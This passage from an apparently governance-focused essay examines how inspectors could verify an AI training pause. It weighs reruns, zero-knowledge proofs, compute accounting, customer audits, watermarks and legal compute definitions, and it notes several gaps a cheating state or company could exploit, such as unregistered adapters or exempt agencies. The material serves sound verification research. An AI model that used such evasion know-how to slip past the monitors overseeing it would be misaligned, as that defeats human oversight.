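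### Lists of permitted operations

The parties could instead agree in advance on which programs the cluster may run. The verifier would keep hashes of the approved serving software and weights, and every recorded output would have to be reproducible with some approved combination. None of the approved programs contains a backward pass, so a rerun would not reproduce a gradient in the outgoing traffic. The parties could also exclude programs that stop partway and return activations, or that return probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

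Checking a program against a list is much easier than deciding what an unfamiliar program does. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavior, such as computing gradients (Rice's theorem). A verifier who wants to allow new programs without inspecting each one must restrict the language they are written in or accept some errors.

A list of approved programs would burden operators who change their software often, because each new version would need approval and delays could keep speed improvements from their customers. Companies that offer fine-tuning, and researchers who use gradients to study how a model works, would have to do that work on other chips under separate rules. To get approval, operators may also have to show somebody their serving code, which is a trade secret. The list limits only the programs that the prover declares, so the verifier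 still needs reruns to confirm that those programs produced the outputs and compute accounting to confirm that nothing else ran.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their price

With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover could show that a recorded output came from the declared model without putting the weights on anyone else's computer. The prover's chips do the computation and construct a mathematical proof that they did it correctly. The verifier can check the proof without learning anything further about the weights, so the sealed-off computers would be unnecessary.

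The obstacle is the computation needed to construct a proof. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. Rinberg and colleagues say current systems take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token and call them impractical. MIRI, working from the same 803-second figure, thinks they may already be practical.

Most of the disagreement comes from two of MIRI's assumptions. MIRI would prove only a random sample of requests, so the time needed to prove every token is irrelevant. It also assumes that one forward pass over a finished answer can check all the tokens together, which spreads the 803 seconds over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds each. On these assumptions, 100 of the 200,000 chips in its example could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If none failed in a day, MIRI could be 95 per cent confident that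 fewer than 0.028 per cent of requests were false. For a model 100 times as large, MIRI expects each proof to take ten times as long, so the same assurance would need 1,000 chips, or half a per cent of the total.

That estimate extrapolates from one model, and proofs for long conversations could take longer. In experiments with tiny models, proving a token took over a million times as long as computing it. If each proof also had to cover all the earlier text in a conversation, 10,000 tokens of context could multiply the proving time by another 10,000. Committing to hashes of the stored working data might avoid this, but the prover would then have more data in which to hide something.

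In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné (2026) is optimistic about these proofs even for training, which takes more computation than inference, but lists thirteen open research and engineering problems. Two difficulties also apply to inference. The proofs work with whole numbers, so they have to imitate the rounding of AI chips, which takes extra computation. They can also contain mistakes that let a prover get a false statement accepted. Kimpson and colleagues cite a finding that a "hollow" model that takes little computation to run can pass some proofs of inference. For now, reruns in a sealed-off facility seem safer, and MIRI treats the proofs as its second option.

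### What these checks catch

The checks affect the routes very differently, even if they work perfectly.

| Work on the monitored cluster | Rerunning recorded outputs | Accounting for time and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Declared model writing rollouts or synthetic text | Passes | Passes, as declared work |
| Declared model scoring or judging another model's text | Passes, if the approved software may return scores | Passes, as declared work |
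| Declared model with an unregistered adapter | Fails | Mostly passes, since an adapter adds little work |
| Undeclared model writing rollouts | Fails | Unexplained time and memory |
| Full or adapter gradients | Fails, because no approved program computes gradients | Unexplained time and memory |
| Activations from frozen lower layers | Fails, if approved programs return only text or scores | Unexplained time, unless disguised as ordinary requests |
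| Training an undeclared model entirely on the cluster | Nothing to rerun until the model leaves | Unexplained time and memory |

Running undeclared models or backward passes therefore becomes risky for the prover. With both reruns and accounting in place, the prover would have to keep any such work within the two checks' margins of error. Reruns matter most for catching the unregistered adapter, because it would barely show up in the accounting.

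In the first two rows, however, the outputs really do come from the declared model, so they pass every rerun, and a larger sample or a better proof would only confirm them. Accounting for the hardware's time doesn't help either, because the verifier has to count this work as explained. A cluster could score 100 per cent on both checks while spending every hour writing training data for a hidden learner.

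## Checking who receives the outputs and what they are used for

MIRI regards the secret use of approved models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to catch. A worked solution to a maths problem is the same text whether a pupil reads it or a model trains on it, so the verifier has to find out who requested it, where it went and how it was used. Most of this evidence comes from business records, traffic patterns and people. It is easier to fake than a hash, and collecting it also reveals information about honest customers.

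### Identifying customers and recording destinations

Banks have to know who their customers are and report suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues propose similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. These companies would verify customers' identities, keep records of their use and turn away those who break the rules. A 2023 US executive order set out to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

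Both schemes targeted customers who rent chips for training. Heim and colleagues leave out services that sell access to a ready-made model, although someone training a model elsewhere could buy synthetic text from one. They add that regulators could extend the same duties to these services.

The bookkeeping could follow the proposal in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026). They study developers who split a training run among several accounts or cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split payments. Cloud companies already hold customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and measure how much data enters and leaves. Under the proposal, each company would report large jobs to a regulator, using an identifier instead of the customer's name, and the regulator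 would add up the jobs that belong together. The companies would not collect customers' code or data. A regulator could keep similar records for text and total the tokens that one customer buys from all monitored clusters.

This would cost little because the companies already hold most of the records. But a record of destinations shows only the first recipient, and the reported distillation campaigns involved thousands of false accounts and resold transcripts. Seferis and Fist also rely on cloud companies to report honestly. MIRI instead assumes that a government and all its domestic companies may be working together, in which case some of the customers may not exist. A verifier could test the list by contacting a random sample of large customers and comparing their copies of requests with the hashed record of the cluster's traffic.

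### Honest customers who look like learners

Requests that serve a learner are often recognisable. The same prompt comes in 16 or 64 times, and the tasks have answers that a program can grade. No person seems to be involved, since traffic continues through the night and nobody asks a follow-up question or complains about a bad answer.

All of these features also occur in honest work. Companies that evaluate models use problems with known answers and repeat each one to measure reliability. Coding agents work around the clock, and some make several attempts at a task and keep the one that passes the tests. Safety researchers repeat prompts to find rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 answers, they need about 3,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Even a single request can be ambiguous. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*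 (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher and a company distilling the model might request in the same words.

The rarity of guilty accounts makes matters worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a cluster has 100,000 business accounts, 20 of which supply hidden learners, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of those 20, or 18 accounts. The result then depends almost entirely on how often it flags an honest one:

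| False-alarm rate | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that supply a learner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,999 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 15% |

Even in the best of these cases, a verifier who treated a flag as proof would be wrong at least five times out of six, so a flag is better used to decide whom to ask. The 1,018 customers flagged at the 1 per cent rate could be required to show what they did with the text. If this second check confirmed 90 per cent of the guilty and cleared 95 per cent of the honest, about 16 guilty and 50 honest accounts would remain flagged. The second check helps this much only if it uses different evidence from the first, because another look at the same request patterns would flag mostly the same evaluators and agents.

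### Limiting what each request returns

Cluster operators could stop returning token probabilities. This would slow ordinary distillation but not prevent it. It would hinder on-policy distillation more, because that method relies on the teacher's probability for every token. The teacher could still give written feedback on an answer, but the learner would get much less information from each answer.

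Honest customers use probabilities to measure a model's confidence, rank search results or find likely errors. Operators could provide probabilities only to registered customers and cap the number of tokens scored. If the list of approved programs excluded any that return probabilities to anyone else, reruns would show whether the operator complied.

Operators can also withhold the model's reasoning and return only its answer or a summary. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) accepts that this could prevent distillation but points out that users lose valuable information. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, dispute that it prevents distillation, citing experiments in which student models gained much of the benefit of the hidden reasoning from answers and short summaries.

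### The operator's own use

Customer records and account limits don't restrict a prover that uses the cluster itself. A company's own researchers don't need an account or have to pay, and they have good reasons to run the model in bulk, such as testing new serving software. The rules would therefore have to cap internal use and count subsidiaries and close partners as internal.

A cap expressed as a percentage of output would allow too much on a large cluster. At Lucid Computing's estimate of 100,000 tokens per second for a rack, 1,000 racks generate 8.6 trillion tokens a day. A 1 per cent cap would let internal users generate 86 billion tokens a day, enough to match the size of DeepSeek's R1 dataset (an assumed 4 billion tokens) in a little over an hour and Phi-4's synthetic text in three and a half days. A fixed daily number of tokens would be tighter. Its main drawback is that it would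 restrict evaluation and safety work, which also takes place inside these companies. A separate allowance could protect this work, provided the verifier audits it more closely than ordinary use.

### Reading a sample of the stored text

Under MIRI's plan, software on the sealed-off computers that rerun requests would also check the sampled text against rules the parties have agreed on, and would release only a result in a fixed format. MIRI's examples include a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. An agreement on a pause could add the production of training data for undeclared models to that list.

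Checking requests at random works poorly because the evidence is in how requests relate to one another. Suppose the verifier checks 100,000 of the 17 billion requests that MIRI's example cluster answers in a day. A run like INTELLECT-2 would send 12,288 prompts a day and collect 16 answers to each. A day's sample would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of including two answers to the same prompt, so the verifier would wait more than 50 years, on average, to find such a pair.

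It makes more sense to sample accounts and read all of each account's requests over some period. At 100 accounts a day, auditors could get through the 1,018 flagged accounts in the earlier example in about ten days. But this is much more intrusive than reading isolated requests, since a day of someone's requests may reveal an illness, a lawsuit or an unpublished invention. Auditors would also still have to infer the purpose from the text. Repetition and graded tasks would justify questioning a customer, but would not be enough to find them guilty.

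### Tracing a student through watermarks

A watermark could provide evidence that a model has trained on the cluster's text. To watermark text, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to generate the random numbers that decide each new token. The text looks ordinary to readers, but anyone with the key can test whether the tokens that the watermark makes more likely appear more often than chance would explain. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up a trace of the same bias, and researchers call a watermark that transfers in this way "radioactive".

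Watermarking doesn't make the text less useful for training. In *TextSeal* (2026), student models trained on watermarked text scored between 77.7 and 81.0 per cent on school mathematics, depending on the watermarking scheme, compared with 78.8 per cent for those trained on unmarked text.

Chang and colleagues, at Meta, developed a test that needs only a suspect model's answers. The investigator asks it 1,900 questions and collects about a million tokens. Software then computes the average gradient that would make a small, unmarked model more likely to write those answers. It does the same for text the teacher wrote with its real key and with 999 decoy keys, and removes whatever unmarked models have in common. The result is a ranking of the keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's:

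p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

If no decoy does as well, p is 0.001, so an innocent model would produce this result once in 1,000 tests. For each of three watermark settings, which differ in how many preceding tokens the key uses, Chang and colleagues tried the method on 1,200 student models with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights. They compared it with the best earlier test of this kind.

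| Preceding tokens used | Students detected at 0.1% false positives | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Most of the misses were students that had failed to learn the task. But the suspects in this table had trained only on watermarked mathematics, and the test works much less well in other conditions. With the three-token setting, it did no better than chance when at most 10 per cent of the training examples carried the watermark. The test also has to use the subject the student trained on. With the one-token setting and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it caught all of another 100 students when they were tested on the type of problem they had trained on, 14 per cent on easier school mathematics, and 1 per cent on general conversation, which is no better than chance. Further fine-tuning on unmarked text also weakened detection considerably,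 but compression that left the student usable made little difference.

Detection is easier when the investigator has more access. A test that used the suspect model's weights still detected most of the students after further fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues call this test idealised because the investigator also had the text the students had trained on, but a verifier of a pause might have nearly the same access, since the prover has to store its outputs. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes tests for four situations, depending on whether the investigator has the model's weights and its training data. It reports strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁵) when no more than 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data carried a watermark. Differences in access and in the tests themselves probably explain much of the gap between this result and the failure at 10 per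 cent.

*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a model left a detectable mark on students trained only on its scores, without seeing any text it had written. The mark appeared in the form of their answers and their choice of strategy. It remained detectable after continued training, and targeted removal reduced it further. This is the closest published work to tracing a declared model used as a judge, where there is no generated text to carry an ordinary watermark.

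Commercial services are beginning to watermark their text for other reasons. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), future Claude models will watermark their text to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic's support pages state that it will do this worldwide, including for text sold through its API, and that eligible bodies such as regulators can use its detector. Android Authority quotes the company's caveats that the detector gives a likelihood, works badly on short samples and has less signal to detect in factual passages.

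A prover that is helping the learner would prefer not to watermark its outputs, so the parties could make the watermark part of the approved serving software and use reruns to check whether the operator applied it. The greater difficulty is that all these tests require at least the ability to query the suspect model. Inspectors can query a hidden learner's model only if somebody releases it, sells access to it or leads them to it. Tracing can deter a prover that hopes to sell or publish its model, but it will not reveal a model that a government uses in secret.

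### Making the text a poor teacher

Anti-distillation methods are meant to make outputs less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known one. It changes the probabilities used to pick tokens, so that the text remains plausible but student models learn less from it. When the teacher model was equally accurate, students trained on this text did significantly worse than those trained on ordinary output.

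Later results are less encouraging. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the method often produces ungrammatical text, nonsensical tokens and endless repetition. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that, in general, stronger protection tends to make outputs less accurate and their language less natural. Javaheri and colleagues found that the effect on a small student largely vanished after reinforcement learning, except at a setting that reduced the teacher's performance by 86 per cent. Even their mildest setting reduced it by 10 per cent.

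During a pause, the method would certainly harm every customer but might not hinder the learner. Watermarking is the better choice because it barely affects customers and may at least produce evidence.

### Inspecting the learner's end

Some training would remain legal during a pause, and a developer could feed a cluster's output into a permitted run. A rule that MIRI gives as an example would help. Developers would deposit hashes of every saved version of a model, and of the training data used between versions, with an independent body. An inspector could then pick a file of training data and ask where it came from. If a model wrote it, the developer would name the cluster and the date, and the inspector could look for the text in that cluster's record.

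Developers usually filter and reformat generated text, which changes its hash, so they would have to keep the originals too. Their records would also have innocent gaps, because the web contains a lot of unlabelled model-written text. Heim and colleagues note that outsiders can't currently verify what type of data a customer trained on without direct access to its code and data. The inspections would therefore be about as intrusive as reruns at the cluster, though they would cover far fewer sites. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to summarize their training content, but the summary is far too coarse for this kind of tracing.

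A hidden learner deposits no hashes, so the verifier has to find its chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on tracking chips through the supply chain, where few companies make advanced ones, rather than on searching for secret data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect satellites and intelligence agencies to reveal the broad outline of a country's investment in computing, but not what its chips are doing.

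Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and these can support a wide range of claims. They may suit this problem particularly well because the operation needs people at both the monitored cluster and the training site. Someone at the monitored cluster has to arrange for the prompts and send out the text, so inspectors could learn of a hidden learner by interviewing staff at a site they already visit.

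### What the law counts as training

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if the rules state which work counts towards it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give the fullest answer so far. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the guidelines set out what counts towards that cumulative total.

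| Work | Counts towards the trained model's total? |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning | Not named, but apparently yes |

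If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Rollouts are counted the same way because they are private, generated and used for training. In its guidelines, the European Commission also tells developers, as a general rule, to include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. While the guidelines were being prepared, companies objected that the computation behind much synthetic data is hard to attribute because the data never reaches the final training mix. The Commission kept the rule but allows an overall error of 30 per cent.

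American state laws are less specific. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. It doesn't mention synthetic data or say whether rollouts from another company's cluster count. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, explicitly extended to models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers have since amended the act.

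Whether a run is legal can depend on which definition is used. Take the earlier example of a student with 32 billion weights that trains on 4 billion tokens. If only the training counts, the run uses less than a tenth of the 10^22 operations at which MIRI's draft agreement begins to require approval. Suppose a declared model with 200 billion weights generated 20 answers for each one kept, for a total of 80 billion tokens. At two operations per weight per token, that took 3.2 × 10^22 operations, about 40 times as many as the training. If the generation also counts, the run uses more than three times the threshold.

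European law requires the developer of the new model, who knows what went into it, to count the compute used to train it. This works for companies that sell their models openly and, since August 2026, risk fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't reach developers who work in secret. A pause would also need to require the cluster's operator to report any sales of text for training. These reports would go to the same body that keeps the new model's compute total.

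### A ban, a budget and users' privacy

A pause could ban the use of permitted models to train others. The rule would be easy to state, and nobody would have to allocate operations between sites. But it would also restrict harmless work by ordinary businesses, such as a retailer that uses a large model to label customer complaints and trains a tiny one to sort them. If such users kept quiet about what they were doing, auditors would find it harder to identify the dangerous cases.

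A compute budget would let these users declare what they do. The operations that generate the data would count towards the new model's limit, and small projects would stay well below it. Users who declare their projects would also leave the pool of suspicious accounts, which improves the odds in the base-rate example. However, a budget only measures operations, and a small, carefully chosen dataset could fit within it and still improve a model considerably. The limit for generated data might therefore have to be much lower than the limit for training in general.

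A budget seems better for training small models, and a ban for training anything near the frontier. The privacy difference between them is smaller than it first appears, because auditors can add up declared use from token counts without reading any text. Undeclared use breaks either rule, and finding it requires the same customer records and account audits in both cases.

Harack and colleagues expect conflicts between transparency and security to be the main political difficulty in some agreements, because intelligence agencies and armed forces will also use these models. Governments may demand that auditors never read requests from these users, even in a sealed environment. A state that helps a hidden learner could then route the learner's prompts through an exempt agency. The parties could limit this by capping the number of tokens in exempt use, which the verifier can count without reading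 them, but the cap would have to be low. At 100 million tokens a day, an exempt agency could collect as much text as the R1 dataset in 40 days.
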